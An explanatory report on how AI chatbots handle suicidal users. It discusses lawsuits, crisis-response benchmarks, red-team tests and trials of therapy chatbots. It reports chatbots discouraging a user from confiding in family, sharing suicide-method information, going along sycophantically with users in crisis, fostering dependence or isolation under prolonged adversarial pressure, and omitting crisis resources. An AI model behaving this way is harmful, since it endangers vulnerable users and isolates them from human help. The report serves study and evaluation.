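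Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst between jobs, died by suicide in February 2025. Her family knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, depressed. NPR reported in August 2026 that she hadn't told her parents, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were, but she had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her friend found the conversation, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages, months after her death, and her parents decided not to sue.

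ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Laura Reiley's daughter, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people about suicide. Reiley has shared the conversation with NPR and now campaigns for the industry to change.

### Four different failures

People often cite these two cases together, but they suggest different problems, and each problem calls for a different remedy.

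The Raines' most serious allegation is that ChatGPT supplied harmful content. They argue in their complaint that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If the allegation is true, the remedy is to make the model refuse such requests and to add a working filter. Everyone in the debate wants that, including those who want chatbots to do the least, so this part of the case has little bearing on whether companies should train chatbots to do crisis counselling.

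The missed escalation in Sophie Rottenberg's case bears much more directly on the dispute. ChatGPT gave her the 988 number, as a chatbot limited to referral would have done. But nobody found out whether she had called, asked what was stopping her, or alerted someone who could reach her. Bridging support might have done the first two, and a clinician on call might have done the third. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature might also have helped, but it launched 15 months after her death, and she would have had to choose somebody in advance.

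Software can also miss how serious a situation is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued the company, acknowledges that some content got past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. The post concerns ChatGPT in general and is not an admission about Adam Raine.

Secrecy is a third problem, and the two families describe different versions of it. The Raines say that ChatGPT actively discouraged their son from confiding in them. A reader of the transcript could check that, and a developer could train a model never to do it. Laura Reiley's belief is an example of the argument that chatbots displace human help. No transcript can settle it, because it concerns what her daughter would have done without a chatbot. The daughter might have told her best friend, or she might have told nobody, since she hid her suicidal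 thoughts even from the therapist she was seeing.

The last problem is that, over months, a chatbot can give replies that each look acceptable while the person gets steadily worse. A friend who had suggested a crisis line in November would probably realise by January that the suggestion hadn't worked. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was trying to make its safeguards work reliably in long conversations and across separate chats. Nine months later, when it introduced safety summaries, OpenAI still called recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge."

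Both sides can cite Sophie Rottenberg's case. Advocates of bridging support can point out that she was given a hotline number and it wasn't enough, while advocates of limits can answer that having a sympathetic listener with unlimited time allowed her to keep everyone else out. Both could be right. A chatbot that tried to persuade her to confide in one person would have addressed both concerns, though she might not have agreed to do it.

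### How often chatbots do harm

Nobody knows how common such cases are. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) reports on a review of 71 news articles that described 36 cases, a count that includes only cases that reached the news. A death is more likely to become news if the family finds the chat, understands what it is and decides to speak publicly. Rottenberg's family learned of her chat only because a friend asked to see her laptop.

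The academic literature is larger but doesn't give a rate either. Diel and colleagues screened more than 3,000 articles and included 119 on possible harms to mental health. Of these, 32 were conceptual discussions of what might go wrong, with no data collected. Another 29, the most relevant here, were empirical studies of people using chatbots for mental-health support or of how chatbots respond to them.

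Eighteen of those 29 used invented messages or patients, which can show that a chatbot is capable of a bad reply, but not how often real users get one or how it affects them. A reply that one person would dismiss might badly hurt another. Only two of the 29 studied actual conversations between patients and chatbots. Five used interviews, and the single cross-sectional survey suggested that few regular users encountered harmful content. But even a small share of users could be a very large number of people for a company with 800 million of them.

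Diel and colleagues conclude that research has not established what effect inappropriate chatbot replies have on users' mental health. They found stronger evidence that people who hand mental tasks to a chatbot do worse on similar tasks afterwards, which is a less dramatic harm. They found little research on suicidal crises beyond studies of the replies chatbots give.

The review deliberately left out research on benefits and warns readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh them. It included preprints and did not grade the studies for quality. Its search ended in November 2025, so it misses a year of research and newer models. Better models would change how often harm occurs, but there was no reliable baseline rate to compare with.

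John Torous, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the review, has likewise said that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI causes nor methods for measuring them, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

### The missing comparison

Even if researchers counted every death that followed a conversation with a chatbot, they wouldn't know whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, because some of those people would have died anyway.

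The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have mentioned their distress to it. Their families would find the conversations, and some of the replies would look terrible in hindsight.

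If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5 per cent, 3,600 more people would die each year, but the increase would be very hard to detect from a collection of news stories. A 5 per cent fall would save 3,600 lives a year and be even harder to detect, because nobody reports a death that didn't happen. The lawsuits would look much the same whether the rate had risen or fallen by that amount.

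Grateful users may overstate how much a chatbot helped them. Many would have felt better by morning whatever they did, as would many callers in the hotline studies that had no comparison group. A person who says a chatbot saved their life may be right, but they can't know what they would have done without it.

To judge whether chatbots helped, we need to compare the 60 per cent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues with the share of similar people who would have taken a positive step without a chatbot. Chatbots helped if that share is 45 per cent, but if it is 75 per cent, because more people would have woken a flatmate or rung their mother, they did harm even though most of their users were satisfied. The effect could also differ from person to person, depending on whom they could otherwise have told.

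The most direct test would be to randomly assign suicidal people to use a chatbot or not. But researchers can't ethically leave the second group without help, and they couldn't stop them from using ChatGPT on their own. A company deciding how to train its chatbot doesn't need that comparison, because people in crisis will talk to the chatbot either way. The useful comparison is between a version that only gives a referral and one that also provides bridging support.

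A company could ask users in advance whether they would take part, as Sona asked its users to accept calls from clinicians. If those who agreed showed signs of suicidal thoughts later, the system would randomly give them one version or the other. Both versions would refuse harmful requests and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. Researchers would contact all participants after a day, a month and six months to ask whether they had told another person, reached a service or harmed themselves. People who agree to take part will differ from people who don't, but random assignment would make the groups given each version alike in that respect.

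Such a trial would have to be large. In the hospital study of safety planning, about 5.3 per cent of patients under usual care showed suicidal behaviour within six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in that rate, researchers would need about 27,000 people in each group, and more if some stopped answering or if the rate among chatbot users were lower. Deaths are so much rarer that even a trial this large probably could not compare them. A much smaller and shorter trial could show whether one version led more users to tell somebody.

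Few hospitals could recruit 54,000 suicidal people for a study. OpenAI estimates that more than a million talk to ChatGPT every week, so the company would have less trouble finding participants than getting their consent, protecting their privacy and keeping in touch with them afterwards. It would also have to be willing to publish the results if they were unfavorable.

The results OpenAI has published from real use so far are about replies. It estimated that its October 2025 update cut by 65 per cent the rate of replies on suicide and self-harm that fell short of its own standard. That is probably good news, but the estimate doesn't measure what happened to the people who received the replies. The company already compares versions of ChatGPT for other purposes. When it tested safety summaries, for example, it checked whether users preferred everyday replies written with or without them,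 and found no meaningful difference.

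## Do current models respond well in simulated crises?

Outside researchers don't have the companies' transcripts, so they write or simulate conversations with suicidal users, send them to chatbots and score the replies. Two large benchmarks (standardised tests) appeared in autumn 2026, with very different results. The median model met 71 per cent of what clinicians wanted on DistressBench, while nearly nine in ten of the set-ups tested on K-Bench scored above 95 out of 100.

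### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, which cover 23 kinds of distress, including suicidal thoughts, grief, psychosis and the aftermath of a suicide attempt. The user writes once in 299 of the conversations and three times in nearly all the others. These messages are scripted, so they stay the same whatever the model replies.

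Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of between 6 and 20 things the reply should do or avoid. A Google model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5 per cent of the drafted criteria, added many more, and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models act as LLM judges, which means that they score other models' replies, and a criterion counts as met if at least two of them agree that it is. The score for a reply is:

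total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose the user who lost a job and feels like a burden gets a sympathetic reply that recognises the danger and refers them to 988. The criteria and weights here are invented for illustration.

| What the reply should do | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the user may be thinking of suicide | 15 | Yes |
| Acknowledge their pain without agreeing that they are a burden | 10 | Yes |
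| Suggest something that could calm them now | 15 | No |
| Give the number for 988 | 18 | Yes |
| Avoid lecturing or blaming them | 6 | Yes |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 5 | No |

The reply earns 49 of 69 points (71 per cent), but would earn 31 (45 per cent) without the number. Each model went through every conversation three times, and its final score is the average.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best, at 88.4 per cent. The median was 71.4 per cent, and an older Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last with 41.2 per cent. Models from the makers of the best-known chatbots were close to the median: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9. The clinicians' sample replies scored 98.7 per cent, but the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how well a counsellor would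 do without seeing them.

The results for each part of a reply are more informative than the totals.

| Part of the reply | Median model (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding lectures and blame | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Showing compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Giving the right crisis resources | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| De-escalation (practical steps to reduce distress) | 46.0 | 74.6 |
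| Disclaimers (saying it is not a clinician) | 8.3 | 84.6 |

In one passage, the paper misprints the median for disclaimers as 83.3 per cent. The true figure looks very bad, but it matters least, because the drafting instructions put a disclaimer in every draft rubric whether or not the situation called for one, and the clinicians cut the weight given to disclaimers to about 5 per cent of the total. Companies may also leave disclaimers out on purpose, since OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with one in its Model Spec.

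The de-escalation result is more worrying, because calming the person is a central part of crisis work. Several models met more than 85 per cent of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. They told users how hard things sounded but didn't help them get through the next few minutes. Scores were about the same when the danger was greater, averaging 70.0 per cent when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9 per cent when the user was already acting.

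### Recognising a crisis but leaving something out

Models missed at least one resource the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service or safety step, in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. Even Muse Spark 1.2 did this in 15.9 per cent of the crises it recognised.

Even in this third of conversations, models almost always offered some help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of them. In 94.5 per cent, the model offered some route to human help, and in 77 per cent it named a crisis line or an emergency service. If the sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2 per cent of all the crises they recognised.

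The scoring rule also makes the gap look larger. The judges scored only the model's last reply, so a model that gave a phone number in its first reply could lose points for not repeating it, even though a good counsellor wouldn't repeat it in every message. This happened in about a fifth of the sampled multi-turn conversations.

The remaining problems are mostly vague or incomplete advice. A model might suggest talking to a professional when the clinician wanted it to name a specific service. This matters most for people who have already turned down the general suggestion.

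Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5 per cent of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the reply. The rate was 34.2 per cent in conversations where the user grew more agitated, but only 0.8 per cent in those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues reached the model through an intermediary service, so they can't tell whose filter it was, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 returned an empty message in only 1.7 per cent of attempts, which raised its overall score. But where both versions replied, the newer one scored slightly lower, at 72.6 per cent against 74.9.

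### Long replies and the models' own preferences

Part of Muse Spark 1.2's lead comes from the length of its replies. Its median reply is 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Longer replies have more chances to meet each criterion, and DistressBench does not deduct points for length. Among replies to the same conversation, longer ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh.

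That adjustment is probably too harsh, because including a crisis number or a safety plan makes a reply longer. Length also does little to explain the missing resources, since the longest replies omitted them almost as often as the shortest. Still, someone in acute distress may not finish reading a 747-word reply.

Models could be leaving out what clinicians want because they can't recognise it, or because they prefer replies without it. To find out which, Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to the clinician's reply that met it. They asked the model which reply was better to send, without labelling either one. Separately, they stated the criterion and asked which reply met it.

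The models could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion, but they rarely judged it the better message. This pattern accounted for 85 per cent of the weight they lost, while failure to tell the two replies apart accounted for only 4 per cent. In 39.4 per cent of the explanations about missing resources, they argued that leaving the resource out was right.

Style probably explains some of this. Models chose the reply that met the criterion 10.4 per cent of the time when a clinician had written it, and 34.0 per cent when another model had. A model's preference between two finished replies also doesn't explain why it wrote its own as it did. But the result suggests that telling models what clinicians look for would not be enough, because they mostly have that information already.

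The models' preferences could also sometimes be right. Three clinicians judged whether they would send each of 492 replies, and they agreed little more than chance would predict. Individual clinicians tended to prefer replies that met more of the criteria, but the difference was modest. The replies they would send met 66.5 per cent of the criteria, and the rest met 58.2 per cent. A high score therefore shows that a reply contains what one clinician asked for, but it is only weak evidence that other clinicians would think the reply good.

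All four authors work or have worked for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the first three places. One of the three judges was also a Meta model, and it was the most lenient. Rein and colleagues checked for favouritism by removing that judge, which lowered the scores of Meta's leading models no more than those of unrelated models. A different set of three judges also produced almost the same ranking. These checks make biased judging an unlikely explanation for Meta's lead, but they can't show whether any developer had trained its models on similar material.

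### K-Bench

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations in which the user responds to the model. They wrote 200 fictional case descriptions and had GPT-4o play each patient for up to 20 turns, revealing details gradually. Most of the patients faced suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often in combination. The other 40 were in no danger and were included to check how models treat people who are merely unhappy.

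The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each combining a model with a particular set of background instructions and a setting for how much it reasons before replying. GPT-4o also served as the judge, using a 47-item rubric. Its ratings matched clinicians' agreed ratings on 94.2 per cent of the items compared across 151 conversations.

The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk, and the same for supportive conversation. They did worse at exploring risk, which means finding out how immediate the danger is, what has brought it on, what has happened before and what might protect the person. Scores for this averaged 79.9, ranging from 22.1 for the weakest configuration to 93.1 for the strongest.

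Simple adjustments did not reliably help. One set of instructions told the model to be a warm source of emotional support, listen before making suggestions and ask short questions. Compared with telling the model only to be a helpful assistant, these instructions lowered the combined score for judging and exploring risk in 37 of 61 comparisons, although they greatly improved one very weak model. Letting the model reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons.

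K-Bench has commercial ties as well. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the engineering and part of the research. Its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, led the study with his wife, Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton. Another author joined OpenAI after finishing his work on the benchmark. The researchers keep the test conversations secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scores are fair.

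### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Several models took both tests, so differences between the models can't explain the gap. The K-Bench figures in this table come from each model's highest-scoring configuration with the ordinary instructions.

| Model | DistressBench | K-Bench, overall | K-Bench, judging and exploring risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.4 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
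| Claude Fable 5 | 69.4 | 98.6 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.9 | 97.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2 | 95.0 | 81.3 |

Much of the gap comes from how each benchmark scores steps the model never took. Some K-Bench conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or referral. The judge marked those items as not applicable, so the model lost no points. DistressBench deducts points for a missing referral even if the user has written only once.

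The benchmarks also differ in how much of the conversation they score. K-Bench scores the whole exchange, so a model gets credit for asking an important question whether it asks on turn 4 or turn 14. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so a model gets credit only for what that reply contains.

K-Bench's overall score also combines seven dimensions, and the average configuration scores above 98 on six of them. A model can therefore explore risk poorly and still get an excellent overall score, as Llama 4 Maverick did.

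Both sets of results can be right. K-Bench shows that leading models can hold a competent, supportive interview if the person keeps talking, but they are much less likely to give specific, practical help in a single message, as DistressBench shows. Someone in acute danger may not stay for 20 turns, so DistressBench's lower scores seem the better guide for the most urgent cases.

A third benchmark, VERA-MH, is stricter still about single failures. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current version, in which a language model plays 100 different users in conversations of up to 30 turns. An LLM judge rates the chatbot on five things:

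- detecting possible risk
- confirming it by asking
- guiding the user to human care
- being supportive
- keeping to the limits of an AI.

For each of these, the judge answers a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, beginning with the most serious failings. The first failing it finds settles the rating, so doing well elsewhere can't offset a dangerous mistake. VERA-MH also penalizes giving an overwhelming amount of advice, so a 747-word reply could lose points.

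Rein and colleagues report that none of the ten general-purpose models tested with VERA-MH scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care, and that detection was the models' strongest area.

VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, which sells mental-health care to employers. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), the company urges employers and policymakers to require the standard when they choose AI tools. If they did, Spring Health would gain influence over a market in which it competes. But the code is open, so anyone can inspect the criteria and run the test.

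### What models do reliably

Although their totals differ widely, the studies largely agree on which parts of crisis work models can do. Models reliably recognise a plain statement of suicidal thoughts and respond with sympathy. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only 1.5 per cent of their detection ratings recorded a failure to notice the risk.

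Models respond less well to hints of a crisis than to explicit disclosures. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent five models 2,046 single messages. Several of the models dealt well with explicit disclosures, but all five were poor with indirect or ambiguous ones. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed 29 papers published or posted up to December 2025 and came to the same conclusion, finding that chatbots did worst when the risk was moderate or the disclosure ambiguous. This is a serious weakness because many people in danger only hint at it. Near-perfect scores for recognising risk on K-Bench suggest that newer models do better, at least when the patient goes on to reveal more.

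Models are much less reliable at asking about suicide. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, 53.3 per cent of the clinicians' ratings for confirming risk were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. These chatbots had noticed the danger but didn't ask about suicide directly, which gatekeepers learn to do in an afternoon. The K-Bench results for risk exploration suggest that the best models have since improved a good deal, but models still differ most in this skill.

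How well a model judges urgency is harder to evaluate, because clinicians disagree about it. When two clinicians rated the same K-Bench conversation for severity of suicide risk, they chose the same level 65.7 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent". GPT-4o matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 77.5 per cent of cases. That is respectable, but GPT-4o was rating finished transcripts with a detailed guide, whereas a chatbot has to judge urgency while the person is still deciding how much to say.

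Safety planning is largely untested, and the little evidence there is isn't good. Kelly and colleagues found no study in which a chatbot, without being asked, recommended limiting access to lethal means. Some DistressBench rubrics include this step, but the published results don't separate it from other resources.

Current models nearly always mention some form of human help once they have recognised a crisis. They are much worse at choosing the right service, dealing with what stops someone from using it, and making sure that a person in immediate danger isn't alone. In the review by Kelly and colleagues, many of the chatbots also took several turns to mention a crisis service.

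Overtly harmful replies are now uncommon when nobody is trying to provoke them, but not rare enough to ignore. In 3.7 per cent of their ratings on AI boundaries, clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues recorded that a chatbot had shared information about possible suicide methods. DistressBench tested newer chatbots, and the median model still failed 5.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm.

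Current models already do much of what a referral-only chatbot needs to do, and the best also provide a fair amount of bridging support. No benchmark shows that they can reliably do the additional work that full crisis intervention requires.

### When the conversation goes on for a long time

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still detect suicidal thoughts that come up late in a long conversation. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different depths into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. At each depth, 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether the statement showed suicidal thoughts. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results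 afterwards.

The F1 score, used here to measure accuracy, combines the share of suicidal statements that are caught with the share of flagged statements that really are suicidal. A perfect score is 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. In every family of models, the score fell as the conversation got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined.

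Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models tested were more accurate than the clinicians at 200 turns, because they had started from a higher level. This is a strong result for the models, and their decline in accuracy does not by itself mean that they became worse than people.

The twelve best models then went through conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The content of earlier turns affected accuracy more than length alone did, and accuracy fell most in conversations designed to push the model off course. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89 per cent of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts, but only 38 per cent in the adversarial conversations.

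This suggests that the models had drifted away from the task but could still recognise suicidal thoughts. It also supports using a separate classifier that receives its instructions again at each check, as long as the conversation hasn't been manipulated. But the models in this experiment had been told to look for suicidal thoughts, while a chatbot helping someone with a custody dispute would have to detect them without that instruction.

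Models also have to keep responding well after they notice a crisis. On DistressBench, they averaged 74.2 per cent when the user wrote once and 68.5 per cent when the user wrote several times. The longer conversations may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that models get worse as a conversation goes on. Rein and colleagues tried to measure the change turn by turn, but gave up because their three clinicians hardly agreed on how safe individual replies were.

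They also asked testers to try to draw one small Google model into bad behaviour over about 40 exchanges. The testers succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations. The most common failure, in 15 conversations, was sycophancy, where the model went along with the user in a crisis instead of stepping in. In ten, it encouraged emotional dependence or isolation. These results show that a model can pass short tests and still fail under prolonged pressure. Because the testers were trying to cause these failures, the numbers don't measure how often they happen to ordinary users.

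K-Bench's results over 20 turns are more hopeful. Strong models kept asking about risk as the patient revealed more, whereas Judd and colleagues had earlier found that a model became less likely to invite further conversation. But 20 turns fit into one evening, and none of these benchmarks covers a relationship that lasts for months. The case of Sophie Rottenberg suggests that some of the greatest danger may lie in such relationships.

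### What simulated patients can't show

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental-health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The users tended to repeat themselves, which the developers have since tried to fix. The instructions also set how openly each user should talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5 per cent of the time. This matters because accurate simulation is hardest for people who disclose very little, who are also the hardest to help.

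Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real people who had talked to a mental-health chatbot, and found similar language. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients who were in no danger, and nobody has shown that the suicidal patients in K-Bench sound like real suicidal people.

Stamatis and Hull (2026) object more generally that most safety tests are small and simulated, and that no one knows how closely they match the way real users write. They audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built chatbot. They could do this because Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, the company behind the research.

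VERA-MH and K-Bench also test models without the banners, helpline links and human reviewers that an app may have, so they may make an app look less safe than it is. An app may also store memories of earlier conversations, which could help it recognise a pattern or lead the user to confide in nobody else. All three benchmarks use English. DistressBench assumes American crisis services, and the version of VERA-MH that clinicians validated included no users under 18.

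The most important limitation of simulated crises is that nobody in them can come to harm. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out that what the chatbot writes doesn't really affect testers who play patients, so their reactions can't reveal damage that builds up over weeks. To approximate these effects, the researchers gave 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems changing levels of hopelessness and confidence, then ran 369 therapy sessions with six AI systems. They found cases in which the AI failed to de-escalate suicide risk.

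Testing chatbots on simulated patients is a useful way to find bad replies before real people see them. But a simulated patient becomes more hopeful because a language model predicts that such a patient would. If the prediction is wrong, a chatbot could score well for replies that leave real people feeling worse.

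## Do trials of mental-health chatbots show benefit, and for whom?

Several randomised trials have tested mental-health chatbots, and most found that depression or anxiety eased somewhat over a few weeks. But the researchers generally excluded anyone at high risk of suicide, so the benefit they found was mostly for people who were not in crisis.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Some of the best results come from Therabot, the purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth. Its developers recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and 104 to a waiting list. The first group could keep using Therabot for another four weeks without prompts.

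The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points out of 27 in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, and only seven people dropped out.

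Dartmouth announced a 51 per cent average reduction in symptoms among Therabot users with depression. That figure includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. People on the waiting list had improved about two-fifths as much as Therabot's users at four weeks, and more than half as much at eight weeks. The chatbot added the difference, about 3.5 points. That is still a good result for a month with an app, given that clinicians consider a five-point fall in one person meaningful.

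The participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect their expectations. They had all chosen to try an AI therapist, about 60 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and around 27 per cent were already receiving other treatment.

### What a waiting list does to the result

Researchers usually express a trial's result as an effect size, which lets them compare trials that used different questionnaires:

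effect size = (average improvement with the chatbot − average improvement without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The effect size grows if chatbot users improve or if the comparison group does badly. People on a waiting list may feel let down, or may delay looking for other help because they expect treatment soon.

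In the largest of the recent trials, published in April 2026 as *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. At the end, Kai's users scored about 2.2 points lower for anxiety than either of the other groups, on a scale of 0 to 21. They scored 2.0 points lower for depression than students on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

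A second paper, apparently on the same trial, gives each group's average scores for 977 students (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*). Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.2 points among students on the waiting list, so more than half of the gap came from the waiting-list group becoming more anxious. Dividing the gap by the spread of scores at the start gives an effect size of about 0.43. If the waiting-list group's anxiety had stayed level, the effect size would have been 0.19.

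Waiting may not have been the cause, though, because anxiety rose just as much in the group-therapy students. Something may have made students in general more anxious that spring and summer, and Kai may have protected its users from it. The paper mentions Israel's chronic exposure to conflict as a possible influence. The therapy, in groups of about 20 led by one psychologist, may also have done little for anxiety. If so, doing better than group therapy is weak evidence that Kai reduces anxiety. For depression, Kai's advantage over group therapy was too small to be convincing.

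The Kai trial also provides the clearest evidence so far about who benefits. Most of the students had mild symptoms, but three in ten of Kai's users started above the usual cut-off for clinical depression. Nearly half of those were below it after 12 weeks, compared with one in seven on the waiting list. Anxiety fell more among lonelier students, by 2.9 points relative to the waiting list, compared with 1.1 points for the least lonely. The lonelier students also wrote about twice as much to the chatbot.

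This result is encouraging for people with nobody to talk to, who are central to the case for crisis support. It doesn't settle whether chatbots displace human help, because the trial's main outcomes were symptoms, well-being and life satisfaction, and a lonely student could become less anxious without telling a friend anything.

### What dropout does

Dropout can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 people start using one. Seventy improve by three points and stay, while the other 30 don't improve and leave. Researchers who count only those who stayed will report an average improvement of three points, but the average for everyone who started is 2.1. Dropout can also hide a benefit if people leave because they feel better.

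Trials usually deal with dropout by analysing everyone in the group to which they were first assigned, which requires estimating the missing scores. This works best when few people are missing. About 35 per cent of each group in the Kai trial had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Equal losses are less worrying than unequal ones, but people may still have left the three groups for different reasons.

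Unequal dropout is a serious problem in a small trial from Hong Kong. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 124 parents to one of the two services. All 62 in the chatbot group completed the questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 in the nurse group did, and the analysis left out the other 21. Depression scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

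The paper describes the chatbot as comparable to the hotline, but these numbers can't support that claim. A trial this small would often miss a real difference. The parents also had few symptoms at the start, averaging about five points out of 27. They answered the second questionnaire straight after their contact with the chatbot or the nurse, although its questions cover the previous two weeks. The "hotline" and the chatbot were both health-information services, and the chatbot's data included vaccination rules, so the result has no bearing on whether a chatbot could do the work of a suicide-prevention line.

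### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Only one of these trials measured how a general-purpose chatbot affected people's symptoms. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 adults for three weeks. They asked 44 to use ChatMind, an app built to deliver a short, goal-centred form of therapy, and 60 to talk to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 got no chatbot.

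Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 compared with no treatment, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, on well-being or on a second depression scale. The lack of a significant effect on the second scale makes the main result less certain, because a real reduction in depression should arguably appear on both scales. The researchers also had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment as a main test.

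ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any outcome. The researchers planned for only enough people to detect a very large effect, so they could have missed a modest advantage for either chatbot. More people dropped out of the ChatMind group, and 39 per cent completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 per cent in the ChatGPT group. So ChatMind may be the better treatment but one that people like less.

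This result slightly weakens the case for purpose-built services, because it suggests that designing a chatbot for therapy may add little for people with ordinary low mood. Supporters' argument about crises, however, rests on the clinicians behind the software, and ChatMind had none in this trial. It redirected users to national helplines when it detected references to suicide or self-harm.

Another trial compared two versions of Woebot, an older therapy chatbot. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 81 adults a generative version, which used a language model, and 79 a scripted version, for two weeks. Users were about equally satisfied with both. They reported that the generative version understood their problems in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the scripted version.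 The trial was not designed to measure whether depression or anxiety improved.

All the authors worked for Woebot's maker. They reviewed 2,207 generated messages and found none that broke their rules against things like giving a diagnosis or medical advice, but a few replies were odd. When one user wrote only that they were hungover, the chatbot remarked that drinking too much can mean having a good time. That reply broke no rule, but it would be a bad one to send to somebody who drinks because they are desperate.

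### The pooled estimate

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. On average, the chatbots reduced symptoms with an effect size of 0.30, so a typical user ended up better off than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

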